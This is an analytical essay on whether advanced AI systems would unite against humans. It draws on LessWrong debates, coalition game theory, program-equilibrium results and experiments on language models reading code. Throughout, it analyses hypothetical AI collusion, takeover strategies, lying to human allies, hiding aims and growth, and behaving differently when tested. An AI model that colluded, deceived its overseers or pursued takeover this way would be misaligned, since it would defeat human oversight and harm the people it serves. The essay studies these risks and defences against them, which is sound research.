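# Would AI systems unite against humans? Theory, historical precedent and evidence from AI agents

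## The claim that AIs would unite against humans, and the objection about horses

Writers on the risks of advanced AI disagree about whether AI systems would side with one another against people. Some expect this by default once such systems are numerous and capable, and compare it with the way humans came to rule over horses and other animals. Others see no reason to expect conflict to divide machines from humans, since people build AI systems, own them and use them for human purposes. The question matters most if there are many AI systems of similar strength. Rivalry among them might then protect people, much as rivalry among firms and armies does today, but only as long as the rivals do not combine.

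An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and acting on its own between instructions. A developer can run many copies of one trained model at once, so thousands of agents may have learned the same things but be working on different tasks for different users. An agent is misaligned if its aims differ from those its developers or users intended. Agents coordinate when they adjust their actions to one another's so that each better achieves its own aims, which is usually harmless. A coalition is a group that pools its power against outsiders and shares what it gains. Collusion is cooperation among agents that works against the people or rules they ought to serve. For example, two pricing programs that quietly cooperated to keep prices high would be colluding, even if they had no aim of acting against humanity.

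### The exchange between Hanson and Kokotajlo

In June 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, published a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, later quoted item 34 in a debate on the forum LessWrong, *Linkpost: Robin Hanson—Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022). The item concerns a world that humanity shares with twenty superintelligences, meaning AI systems far more capable than any person. Each has a different utility function, a score for outcomes that the system acts to raise. Yudkowsky thought the obvious equilibrium was that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". An equilibrium is an outcome that no party can improve for itself by changing course alone. His reason was that superintelligences could strike bargains by reasoning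 about each other's code, and humans could not take part because they cannot do that reliably.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, published *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* on 23 June 2022. He expected AI to spread as earlier technologies had, with many competing suppliers, gradual improvement and systems about as specialised as human workers. People mostly help and harm each other through roles such as employer and employee or landlord and tenant, and competition limits the harm because a tenant, for example, can find another landlord. Hanson saw no reason for competition to stop limiting harm when AIs filled these roles. A clever AI would face AI competitors, and the humans who dealt with it would have AI advisers.

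Hanson gave Yudkowsky's alternative one sentence, in which he called it quite implausible that all AGIs (artificial general intelligences, able to do most mental work) would "naturally coordinate to merge into a single system" and so escape the checks that competition provides. He did not argue the point there or cite a text for it; Kokotajlo supplied the link to Yudkowsky's item 34. That item matches Hanson's wording only loosely, since parties can cooperate without merging. Yudkowsky's next item is closer, because it says that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent.

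Kokotajlo defended a weaker premise than Yudkowsky's. He wrote in the LessWrong thread that even if AIs coordinated no better than humans do, they would more likely than not join in a coup, seizing power from the people they served, once it had a high chance of success. Their goals would probably differ systematically from human goals. Even if the AIs did not all want the same thing, that difference would make "all the AIs against the humans" a focal point, an option that stands out enough that people or agents who cannot talk expect each other to choose it. For example, two friends who lose each other in a railway station may both go to the big clock. Kokotajlo called the outcome a "schelling-pointy equilibrium", after the economist Thomas Schelling, who made the idea of focal points famous. He added that humans had ganged up in this way on horses, farm animals and the rainforest, and that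 European colonisers had done the same to native peoples while fighting each other.

Kokotajlo also considered other alliances. With twenty AIs and humanity, any of the twenty-one parties could be the one left out, and he allowed that nineteen AIs might join the humans against the twentieth. But the winners would then have to decide whom to exclude next. Since AIs would be gaining power quickly relative to humans, the human faction would eventually burden its partners more than it helped them. Before that, he expected each AI faction to recruit human supporters by lying to them. He also found it quite plausible that rival factions would never form, because all the AIs would have similar values, perhaps as copies of one base model or as products of similar training.

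Hanson had read Kokotajlo's year-by-year scenario, which ran up to 2026, and did not see what in it called for preparation. Kokotajlo replied that misaligned chatbots would become capable planners by about 2027 and gain influence, slowly and then fast, until some coalition of AIs controlled the long-term course of the world. Hanson answered that he could believe AIs would become powerful, but not that they would naturally form a coalition against people. He did not think the comparison with horses helped, because horses are terrible at coordination compared with humans. Horses also did not build humans, or bring them into a horse society in which each human began in the service of a particular horse.

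These objections are of different kinds. The objection that horses coordinated poorly is about why they lost. Kokotajlo immediately agreed that this was a big part of the reason, but replied that "humans are terrible at coordination compared to AIs". Both are empirical claims. The objections about building and service are about whose side an AI would be on to begin with. Superior coordination does not answer them, because an AI could be superb at coordination and use it for the firm that runs it.

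Kokotajlo agreed that making the AIs gives humans a huge advantage, but only in so far as they solve alignment (getting AIs to have the aims their makers intend) or limit what AIs can do. He thought the service relationship hardly mattered, and told a story to show why. Atlantis is an island with the technology of ancient Greece, great mineral wealth and cliffs along its whole coast, so no army can land without permission. European traders arrive in 1500. Atlanteans may use European guns, but their law forbids anyone to learn a foreign language or understand European ideas. This ban represents humans' inability to keep up with AI research. Atlanteans buy European slaves and hire European servants, craftsmen and entrepreneurs. By 1800 the newcomers outnumber them a hundred to one and run the economy, including its management and research. Although every European came in on Atlantean terms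 and the change was gradual, Kokotajlo found it wildly implausible that the Atlanteans would still be in charge.

The story answers the view that starting out as the master is enough, but it responds less well to Hanson's doubt about the coalition. Kokotajlo's Europeans are a separate people from the first day, with a common origin and languages that their employers may not learn. Hanson was questioning whether AIs would be a separate people at all. Developers train AI systems on human writing, and then to be useful to the people who employ them. That training may fail, but the claim that it will needs its own argument.

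### Two neighbouring claims

People often confuse the coalition claim with the fear that one AI will take over alone. Hanson's post is mostly about that fear. In the "foom" picture, as he described Yudkowsky's view, the world is full of weak, slowly improving computers until a single uncontrolled AGI suddenly appears and overwhelms every other power on Earth. Such an AI needs no allies, but its rise depends on lumpy progress, meaning a few breakthroughs big enough to carry one team's system far beyond everyone else's. Hanson argued that the history of innovation, computing and machine learning gives little sign of lumps that size. Kokotajlo replied that many people who expect smooth progress still worry about AI coups, and named the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Hanson's evidence about lumps doesn't count against the coalition claim, because a coalition of AIs could take over in a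 world of smooth progress where no single system could.

The other related risk is displacement without any coalition. AIs could come to do most of the work and make most of the decisions, each faithfully serving its own user, and many people could still end up with less income or less say. Hanson listed the displacement of workers separately from coups. He also listed separately the worry that faster change might push culture and institutions out of the range in which society holds together, which he regarded as a worry about change in general more than about AI. The horse example fits displacement at least as well as it fits Kokotajlo's use of it, because motor vehicles replaced working horses without any conspiracy among drivers. Displacement and coups also call for different responses, such as unemployment insurance for displaced workers and monitoring for secret messages between agents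 to help prevent a coup.

### Four questions inside the claim

The claim that AIs would unite against humans and prevail assumes that AIs would share interests that set them against people, could coordinate, would choose each other over human allies, and would win. Each of these could be true without the next being true. For example, workers in rival firms share interests but seldom strike together, and allied states coordinate closely but still pick partners outside the alliance.

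| | Yudkowsky | Kokotajlo | Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared interests | Not needed: the twenty have different goals | AI goals are probably unlike human ones, and quite plausibly similar to each other | Doubtful: each AI begins in the service of particular people |
| Ability to coordinate | Yes, by reasoning about each other's code | Yes, and better than humans, though human level would do | Doubts that all AIs would naturally combine |
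| Choice of ally | Each other, since humans cannot take part | Each other in the end, perhaps with humans as dupes for a time | Sees no reason for AIs to line up against humans |
| Success | Yes | Yes, because they would wait for good odds | Grants that AIs could become powerful |

The sharpest disagreement is over whom the AIs would choose as allies, and the answer depends on how many AIs are misaligned. Kokotajlo's focal point, "AIs against humans", works if nearly all of them are. If half the powerful systems did what their users wanted, those systems would side with the humans, and AIs against humans would no longer be the natural division. Kokotajlo assumed misalignment in his scenario, and Hanson did not address the question in the thread.

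Hanson continued the debate in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), a response to a new book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He summarized part of the book's core argument as the claim that you can't tell much about what a mind will want outside its training just from knowing that it was trained on data. If that is right, there is as much reason to expect AIs' aims to differ from one another as to expect them to differ from human aims. Any shared interests would have to come from something else, such as an origin in the same model or a common wish not to be shut down.

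Some of the misunderstanding in this debate comes from the word "naturally". Hanson used it both in his post and in his comment on horses, and Yudkowsky called his equilibrium "natural", but AIs might combine for different reasons. They might do so because people built them to work in teams and gave them the channels to do it. Training with similar data and methods might also unintentionally leave them with similar aims or a habit of favouring their own kind. Or each AI might work out that joining the others would serve its own separate aims. Developers could also design against combining. Kokotajlo thought it might be possible to train AIs to be bad at coordinating by rewarding them strongly for betraying each other, though he did not expect this to happen by default.

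Item 34 is a claim about what AIs would calculate, and so is most of what Kokotajlo wrote, apart from his remark about copies of one model, which is about training. This distinction affects what counts as evidence. Experiments on present-day models can show whether training has made them favor one another, but they show much less about what a far more capable system would calculate. The theory of coalitions and the record of human alliances are more informative about that. An AI that has never shown any fellow feeling for other AIs might still join them if it calculated that doing so was to its advantage, and would leave if that changed.

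### An argument that begins after the coalition has formed

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a well-known case in 2022 that AIs could defeat all of humanity combined. He addressed only the question about success, not the other three. He asked readers to suppose that, "for some weird reason", humans keep designing AIs that coordinate with each other to overthrow humanity, and then worked out what would follow.

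Karnofsky assumed an AI system, arriving around 2036, that could do anything a person working remotely at a computer can do but need not be superintelligent. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it. By estimates he took from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, the computers used for training could afterwards run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and roughly 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money, rent more hardware and run more copies. People could still switch off their servers, so the copies would need a safe base. They might get one by recruiting or deceiving human allies, or by hiding their real work on a company's own machines.

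Karnofsky took up the objection that many companies and governments would have AIs of their own, which is close to Hanson's point about competition. He replied that a balance of power would not help if the AIs had different goals from humans and were willing to coordinate against them, because the outcome would then depend on the total strength of AIs against the total strength of humans. The reply is sound, but Hanson denies that those conditions would hold.

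The assumption also removes the collective action problem that real rebels face. All would gain if enough took part, but each is tempted to leave the effort or risk to others. Karnofsky likened his AIs to a population on the eve of a revolution, avoiding isolated and doomed attacks until it sees a chance to rise together. Without the assumption, an AI that moved first and alone could expect its developer to shut it down or retrain it, and an AI that reported the plot might earn its users' trust.

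When a reader raised the matter, he replied that it was outside the scope of the piece. He said it was unclear whether AIs would share many goals, or would find it easier to coordinate with each other than with humans. He thought each was at least reasonably likely if developers built all the AIs by very similar processes, since they would then resemble each other more than they resembled people. Similarity may well make it easier for two AIs to predict each other, but it does not make them allies. Two copies of the same model are opponents if each is trying to help its own user beat the other's.

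## Whom would an AI choose as an ally?

Since the 1950s, sociologists and political scientists have studied how parties choose allies, usually in groups of three, the smallest in which anyone has a choice of ally. They take each party's aims as given and model its choice using only strength and gains. Their models are therefore a good test of Yudkowsky's item 34, in which the superintelligences feel no loyalty to one another and choose allies by calculating what they would gain.

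### Why two strong parties compete for a weak one

In 1956, the sociologist Theodore Caplow published a theory of three-member groups, or triads. He assumed that a stronger member can control a weaker one and will try to, that controlling two others is better than controlling one, and that allies' strengths add up. In a triad with two equally strong members and one weaker one, the strong two could join to control the third, but neither would control the other. If one of them joins the weak member instead, it controls its partner and, through the alliance, its former equal as well. So Caplow expected the weak member to end up on the winning side. *On Coalition Formation in Simple Games* (Shenoy, 1978) quotes his statement that this member "will be welcomed as an ally by either" of the others.

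Vinacke and Arkoff tested the theory in 1957 with a board game. Each player was assigned a weight and moved by the roll of a die times that weight, and the first to finish won 100 points. At any time, two players could combine their weights and agree how to split the prize. According to Shenoy, they ran 90 games with two strong players and one weak one. The weak player allied with a strong one in 64 games, the two strong players allied with each other in 15, and nobody allied in 11.

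William Gamson, another sociologist, dropped Caplow's assumption that players want control. His 1961 theory assumes instead that everyone expects an ally to demand a share of the gains in proportion to the strength it brings. A player then does best in the winning coalition with the least total strength, because its own contribution makes up more of the total. Political parties that govern together do tend to divide the ministries roughly in proportion to their seats.

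The political scientist William Riker reached a similar conclusion in 1962. He argued that when one side's gain is the other's loss, players build coalitions only as large as they think they need to win, because each extra member means splitting the winnings with one more player. This argument requires inferring each member's winnings from the coalition's total, and Butterworth (1971) looked for a stronger justification for that step in *A Research Note on the Size of Winning Coalitions*.

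Now suppose that two AIs, A and B, have strength 4 each and humanity has 3, and that a coalition needs 60% of the total to win. The total is 11 and the threshold is 6.6, so any two can beat the third. Under Gamson's rule, each AI would get 4/8 of the gains by allying with the other, but 4/7 by allying with the humans. Both AIs therefore prefer the humans, who can choose between them. Riker's principle also predicts an alliance between the humans and one of the AIs, because 7 is the smallest winning total. Neither AI has to like people to prefer them as allies, because the humans are strong enough to complete a winning coalition but would get only 3/7 of the gains.

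This result depends on Gamson's rule and on the allies keeping their word. Suppose instead that the parties can haggle. A and the humans agree on 4/7 and 3/7. B would get nothing, so it offers the humans half. A, now left out, offers B 60%. The humans then offer A half, and so on. Game theorists say that a division is in the core if no group can do better for all its members by acting alone. In this game the core is empty. Any two parties can take everything, so a stable division would have to give each pair the whole prize. But if one pair has the whole prize, the third party has nothing, so the other two pairs can't both have the whole prize too.

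In the board game, the experimenters made an alliance permanent once two players had formed it, but an AI and a government would have no experimenter to hold them to an alliance.

### What happens as the AIs grow

If each AI grows to 40 while the humans stay at 3, the total is 83 and the threshold is 49.8. A and the humans together have 43 and lose, while A and B have 80 and win. The core is no longer empty, but every division in it gives the humans nothing. If the humans held any share, A and B could win without them and split that share between themselves. The core leaves open how A and B divide the prize, since neither can win without the other. Shenoy calls a player in the humans' position a dummy, because no coalition needs it to win.

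The change comes suddenly, and much earlier than 40. If both AIs have strength s and the humans have strength 3, one AI and the humans can win only if s + 3 is at least 60% of 2s + 3, which holds up to s = 6. Until then, the humans become more attractive allies as the AIs grow stronger. By Gamson's rule, an AI's share in an alliance with them rises from 57% at strength 4 to 67% at strength 6. At strength 7 the alliance can no longer win, so it is worthless. The AIs' eagerness to ally with humans would therefore be a poor measure of a government's security, because it would peak just before the humans stopped mattering to the outcome.

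The result depends more on the threshold than on the humans' small size. If a bare majority were enough, 43 out of 83 would win, and the humans would be as good an ally at 3 against 40 as they were at 3 against 4. But A and B would then have to stay almost exactly level, because B would win alone if it had 44. The example also assumes that human strength always helps. Kokotajlo pointed out to Hanson in 2022 that an AI at war might find it useful not to worry about collateral damage to people. An AI with human allies would have to worry about it, so the humans could even weaken their side.

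People don't always play as the core predicts. Vinacke and Arkoff also ran 90 games in which one player outweighed the other two combined and so could win without an ally. In 21 of them, the strongest player allied with a weaker one anyway and gave away part of the prize. These players may have been confused or kind, and it would be unwise to expect an AI to act the same way for either reason.

### Who is next

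The example so far ends when the winners divide the gains, but in reality A and the humans would still have to live with each other after defeating B. If A then has at least 60% of their combined strength, it can take everything. With a strength of 4 against the humans' 3, A has 57%, which is just too little, but with 4.5 it has exactly 60%, which is enough.

| Strength of each AI (humans 3) | Can one AI and the humans beat the other AI? | Could that AI then overpower the humans? | AI's share with the humans by Gamson's rule |
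|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | No | 57% |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | 63% |
| 6 | Yes, just | Yes | 67% |
| 7 | No | Does not arise | None |
| 40 | No | Does not arise | None |

If A's strength is between 4.5 and 6, the humans are valuable to it as an ally against B but helpless against it once B is defeated. Even if A's strength is 4, the humans should consider how much it will grow before B is defeated, because growth of one eighth is enough to let A break the bargain. A has little reason to keep a promise to a partner that is about to become weak, and the humans can see this as well as A can. The two AIs don't have this problem with each other as long as they grow at similar rates, because neither comes near 60% of their joint strength.

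This conclusion is slightly weaker when the outcome of a fight is uncertain. *Power Consolidation* (Polborn and Polborn, 2025) models a ruling group of three in which nobody can promise not to attack later. A side with strength a beats a side with strength d with probability a^α / (a^α + d^α), so a higher α makes strength matter more relative to luck. In this model, members may join forces even though they foresee turning on each other, because the weaker ally still has some chance of winning the second fight.

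In the running example, with α = 2, the humans do about as well by joining A in a war against B as by keeping the peace. A and the humans beat B with probability 49/65, or about 75%. The humans then beat A with probability 9/25, or 36%. Their overall chance of winning both fights is about 27%, almost the same as the 3/11 of power they hold in peace.

In Polborn and Polborn's model, strengths stay constant. If A's strength instead grows to 40 before the second fight, the humans' overall chance of winning falls to 0.4%. They would do better to fight both AIs at once today, with a 12% chance. A's chance rises to 75%, compared with 44% if it had teamed up with B. So an AI that plans a betrayal has the strongest reason to choose the humans, and its choice is poor evidence of how it will treat them later.

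Expected growth can also lead to an earlier fight. Polborn and Polborn describe models by Fearon (1995) and Powell (2006) in which a strong country starts a war because it fears that its opponent will gain on it during peacetime. People who can still switch AIs off are in roughly that position. A misaligned AI could work this out and would then have reason to hide both its aims and how fast it was growing.

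Kokotajlo expected any alliance of AIs and humanity to drop the humans in the end. But the risk of being removed next can also deter AIs from turning on humans. In a model by Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, which Polborn and Polborn build on, the stronger side always wins. If AI A has a strength of 5, AI B has 4 and the humans have 3, the two AIs could remove the humans together. But A would then be stronger than B and remove it too, so B refuses to take part. The humans refuse to join either AI for the same reason. No one attacks, and the humans survive because B needs them as a counterweight to A.

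If the AIs are equal at 4 each, this protection disappears. Neither could remove the other afterwards, so they can safely join against the humans. An even balance among AIs is the dangerous case in this model, and equal numbers of copies on similar hardware would come close to it. Inequality protects the humans only up to a point, since an A that outweighed B and the humans together could remove both.

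Human conspirators often fail to look this far ahead. Polborn and Polborn open with the example of the Soviet leadership after Lenin's death in 1924, when Kamenev and Zinoviev helped Stalin against Trotsky. Stalin then turned on them with the support of Bukharin, Rykov and Tomsky, and by 1930 he had expelled those three from the leadership too. AIs that planned better than Kamenev would be slower to join a coup if its other members might become more powerful than them.

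### From predicting each other to joining each other

Some people hope to play misaligned AIs off against one another, since AIs whose aims differ from ours probably also have different aims from each other. The online essay *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues against that hope.

Its author first argues that reasoners who keep improving should come to reason alike, because some action is best for any goal and situation. Each superintelligence could then predict the others by examining its own thinking, much as a person could predict an identical copy better than a stranger. Each would conclude that if it decides to conspire and share the gains honestly, the others will too, so they could form a conspiracy without communicating. Humans could not take part because they do not reason the same way. The author compares them to a third criminal questioned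 separately from two others who know each other well enough to invent matching alibis. The third criminal's story does not match, which exposes it as a lie.

Being able to predict each other's choices is not enough to make the two AIs ally. At 4-4-3, each can predict that the other would prefer to ally with the humans. Even if A is certain that B will choose A, A still does better with the humans, where it gets 4/7, than with B, where it gets half.

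The argument needs the stronger assumption that each AI treats its own choice as determining the other's. If A turns to the humans, so does B. The humans pick one of them, so each AI has a 50% chance of getting 4/7 and otherwise gets nothing, an average of 2/7. If A turns to B, B turns to A, and each gets 1/2. AIs that reasoned this way would choose each other even when the humans were the more attractive partner.

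So the essay's conclusion can follow only if the two AIs are in the same position and know it. If the humans run A's servers, for example, or made their first offer to A, the two AIs face different decisions, and the same method of reasoning can lead them to different choices. The essay's premise allows for this, because the best action depends on the goal and the situation, and the two AIs are assumed to have different goals.

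The author considers this first argument plausible but unnecessary, and says the same of two others, about AIs reading each other's code and hiding messages in ordinary text. The common-sense case is that powerful parties talk to each other more, and faster, than to weak ones. In the author's story, two industrial nations that hate each other arrive in a tribe's territory. The tribe offers to help one of them trap the other and asks for little in return. It is a good offer, but that nation meets its rival far more often than it meets the tribe. When it hints at the offer to gain small advantages, the rival catches on and makes a better one.

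Speed of this kind would matter most when the core is empty, meaning that no division is stable, as at 4-4-3. The outcome then depends heavily on who can make the next offer before the others react. Suppose A and the humans have agreed on 4/7 and 3/7. B would rather have 40% than nothing, so it can offer A 60% and close the deal before the humans hear of it. Fast bargaining among AIs could thus leave people out of the winning alliance while they were still strong enough to decide a contest between A and B. Speed would matter less if people had AI negotiators they could trust, which would fit Hanson's expectation that humans would have AI advisers.

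A commenter on the essay objected that engineers can build AI services that handle one request at a time, keep no record of it and receive no information about who sent it, which would make it hard for them to conspire. That design suits a program that checks a treatment plan, but not agents that work for hours and keep notes. Another commenter disputed the essay's historical examples, arguing that rival colonial powers fought each other and formed alliances with native peoples.

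### The AI that informs on the others

*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025) reposts Vitalik Buterin's critique of AI 2027, a scenario of AI takeover that Kokotajlo wrote with others. In the comments, Lukas Finnveden wrote that AIs with entirely different development histories might all turn out misaligned, and might then collude to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Tom Davidson asked why they would collude with each other rather than with some human group. He wrote that a single misaligned faction that sided with people "could dob in all the others", meaning inform on them.

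I think the risk of an informer is the best objection to the coalition claim, because any one member could expose the plot without help. Suppose twenty AIs are in the plot and each has a 5% chance of informing. If they decide independently, the chance that all twenty keep quiet is 36%. An AI that suspects another is about to inform also has a reason to do so first.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. A thousand copies of one model may all make the same choice, in which case the plot effectively has only one potential informer. In the same thread, Abram Demski doubted that having more AI companies would help much, since even hundreds of them would train their systems with similar methods and data.

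Finnveden favoured offering deals to AIs but did not expect this to reliably prevent takeover, partly because he thought people were unlikely to make a credible offer of a large share of all future resources, even to save themselves. The offer needed to win over one AI shrinks as more AIs join the plot. If twenty AIs expect to split all future resources equally and think they have an 80% chance of success, each one's expected share is 4%. But that is still far more than any company or government could credibly promise.

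Davidson replied that a few people could make an offer without the consent of all humanity, and that an AI might not need much. If each extra unit of resources is worth less to it than the last, it could prefer a modest, certain reward to a gamble on a share of the resources in space. Finnveden accepted this and said he had been talking about resource-hungry AIs, to which the objection applies less.

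They also disagreed about whose promises an informer could trust. Davidson thought that people had the advantage because they can bind themselves through law, while plotters who are lying and breaking the law to seize power have little reason to trust each other. Revolutionaries often turn on one another for this reason. Finnveden expected the AIs to rely less on promises than on making sure each kept some bargaining power after the takeover. In the 4-4 case above, each AI keeps that power because neither can remove the other.

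In a separate exchange, the commenter GideonF suggested that one misaligned AI might use humanity's resources to defeat two others and keep, say, 80% of everything, more than it would get from a three-way split. Thane Ruthenis answered that people could neither verify nor enforce such a deal with a superintelligence, which would betray them once they were no longer useful. Ruthenis also argued that any tools it gave them for checking its good faith would have hidden flaws. This is a serious problem for a deal that has to last for centuries, but it matters less with an informer that wants its reward now and hands over evidence people can check for themselves.

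The other main dispute was whether people could check an AI's claims about other AIs. Finnveden expected that at some level of AI capability, people would no longer be able to judge which AI was telling the truth about the others. Davidson thought some evidence would remain easy to understand, such as an AI's attempt to copy itself out of its developer's computers, or experiments showing that it knew an answer and withheld it. He allowed that plotters might stick to schemes too complicated for an informer to explain, but noted that this would limit what they could try. Elsewhere in the thread, Kokotajlo doubted that evidence would be enough. He wrote that some employees might conclude that their company's AI was evil, but would not be able to persuade enough colleagues to act.

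The informer is therefore most useful early, while people can still follow the evidence and shut systems down. That is also when the humans in the three-party example are worth having as allies.

### When the humans are not one party

The example treats humanity as a single player with strength 3. Suppose humanity is instead three groups with strength 1 each, while each AI still has strength 4. A and two of the groups have a combined strength of 6, which is below the threshold of 6.6, so A needs all three. Any one group can block the alliance or hold out for more, whereas an alliance with B requires only B's agreement. Humans are therefore a much less convenient ally when divided, even though their total strength is the same.

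*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models why people who face a common threat may fail to unite against it. In the model, a movement to restrict AI to uses that support human workers fights a series of battles against a movement to let AI replace them. A side that has split into parts sends only one part into each battle. If the replacement movement has twice the total strength but is split into ten parts, the model's formula gives a united restriction movement an 80% chance of winning. That chance falls to a third if the restriction movement is split into five parts, and to about one in a thousand if it is split into ten.

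In the model, uniting requires every member to agree to give something up. A member agrees only if the benefit of victory, discounted for delay and multiplied by the increase in the chance of winning, exceeds what it gives up. Going from five parts to one raises that chance by about 47 percentage points, so victory has to be worth a little over twice what the member gives up. Park and Tegmark identify several kinds of member who would refuse. Some care little about the future, underestimate the harm or expect to gain from the other side's victory. Others think the threat is too strong for unity to help, or too weak to require it. An AI that wanted to keep people apart could encourage any of these beliefs, including different ones in different groups.

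Park and Tegmark wrote about people, but their condition also applies to AIs considering a plot. An AI that thought the plot was hopeless would stay out. An AI that was sure the others would succeed without it might also stay out, provided they would still give it a share.

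## Whether AIs could coordinate better than people

Besides choosing each other, members of a coalition must have some reason to trust each other's promises, act at the right moment, and keep the plan from anyone who could stop it. Kokotajlo's answer to Hanson about horses assumed that AIs would be far better at all this than people. When a reader of the 2022 thread asked for the key texts on the subject, Kokotajlo knew of none that made the whole case, so he gave four reasons of his own.

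He thought humans were far from optimal at coordination, so AIs should eventually do it better, as with most things people do imperfectly. AIs might also have methods that people lack, such as reading each other's source code. Social technology, such as contracts and courts, has improved over history, and he expected that to continue. Finally, AIs might not need any new methods, because humans have carried out coups and uprisings without them, and conspirators who were each a little smarter and more rational than a human would probably manage too.

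Most of these reasons support a weaker claim than the one Kokotajlo needs. A coalition against humans requires AIs to coordinate better with each other than with people, but a better kind of contract, for example, could bind an AI to a person as well as to another AI. Mildly superhuman conspirators would face mildly superhuman guards wherever people had loyal AIs to watch the others. The possible new methods matter most, because they might give AIs a way to trust each other that people could not share.

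### Reading each other's code

Game theorists usually study trust with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and each gets the following payoff:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does. Two self-interested players therefore both defect and score 1 each, although they would have scored 3 each if both had cooperated. Two AIs in a plot are in this position if each would gain by reporting the other (defecting) rather than keeping quiet (cooperating).

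Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, changed the game by having each player submit a computer program that reads the other player's program and then chooses for the player. Tennenholtz considered a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate and each player gets 3. If one player switches to any other program, the texts no longer match, so the opponent's program defects and the switcher gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, and Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. The players do not need to trust each other, meet again or have a court to enforce the deal.

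Tennenholtz extended the result to games with any number of players. Suitable programs can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if all the others punished it. Each program contains the deal and a punishment for whoever departs from it, so a set of such programs would work much like a binding conspiracy. But the proof only covers players who deviate one at a time, so two who deviated together might still break the deal. Many outcomes can also be equilibria, including one in which everyone defects, so the players would have to settle on a deal beforehand and write it into their programs in exactly the same words.

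That last requirement makes the scheme brittle. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) points out that the comparison fails if a program is rewritten, even when the new version does the same thing. If one player renamed a variable, both players would defect instead of cooperating.

A more robust approach uses proofs about what the other program will do. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) analyses a program called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". DupocBot searches for a proof, up to some maximum length, that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can therefore cooperate with programs written differently from itself, and no opponent can exploit it.

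Two DupocBots cooperate with each other if the maximum proof length is large enough, even though each needs a proof about the other. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement. Take the statement that both DupocBots cooperate. If it had a short enough proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that such a proof exists.

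The results depend on details that look minor. CupodBot reverses DupocBot's rule, cooperating unless it finds a proof that the other program will defect. Both programs cooperate with a program that always cooperates. But Duclaux and colleagues proved, and checked by computer, that DupocBot defects against CupodBot, while CupodBot cooperates and gets nothing. Two CupodBots defect against each other, because the statement that both defect now proves itself.

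Today's AI models don't have a program of this kind to show each other. They are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training. Nobody can yet work out from the weights alone how a model will act in every new situation. Two AIs could check that their weights were identical, but an agent's behaviour also depends on its instructions and on what it has read since it started work. Sceptics compare AIs coordinating by reading each other's code to people coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans. Both the AIs and the people would need to understand much better what they were looking at.

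Even ordinary programs can be hard to judge from their source code. Glass describes a 2013 tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. The top three programs ignored the code and played randomly.

Language models are much better at this. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the strategies' names, and 84% when they scrambled nearly every name in the code. Models have improved a great deal since then. But the strategies came from a public library, and their programmers weren't trying to fool a reader.

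Because its own weights are hard to interpret, an AI could try writing a readable program and letting that program act for it. The other AI would then have to check that the program was really in control and that the first AI could not switch it off before their plan was complete.

Glass replaces the program with a plain-language document. In his game, one player decides whether to share a sum with another or keep it all, and a language model works out the decision from both players' documents. In a tournament of nine strategies, the one that always shared and the one that always kept everything came last. Conditional strategies, such as sharing only with those who would share in return, did better. AIs, people and companies could all easily exchange such documents. But in Glass's game the language model carries out the strategy in the document, so a player can't break a promise. Outside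 the game, an AI could send a sincere-sounding statement of its strategy and then ignore it.

### How much they would need to know

AIs might be able to cooperate without understanding each other completely. Duclaux and colleagues tested this with eight simple programs, giving each only partial information about its opponent. Their measure of transparency runs from 0, when a program gets no information about which opponent it faces, to 1, when it gets complete information. They also varied the programs' caution. At a caution of 0.8, a program cooperates only if it assigns at least 80% probability to facing an opponent it would cooperate with if it were certain of that opponent's identity.

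At that level of caution, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. At a caution of 0.5, programs that received information about each other's behaviour needed a transparency of only 0.14 to cooperate. Fully cautious programs needed complete transparency.

If this carried over to real AIs, they could collude while knowing less than half of what there was to know about each other, and a slight change in what they could learn might start or stop the collusion. Toy programs are very different from neural networks, though. The sharp jump also depends on how Duclaux and colleagues treated a few pairings whose outcome depends on an open problem in logic. When they made the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but without a single threshold.

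One of their theorems applies more widely. If each player can change what it does without changing what the other sees, partial transparency doesn't help, and the only stable outcomes are those of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues connect this with AI models that can tell when they are being tested. Such a model can behave well in the test and differently afterwards. An AI testing a possible accomplice would have the same problem as a human tester, because the accomplice might keep quiet in every rehearsal and report the plot when it was real.

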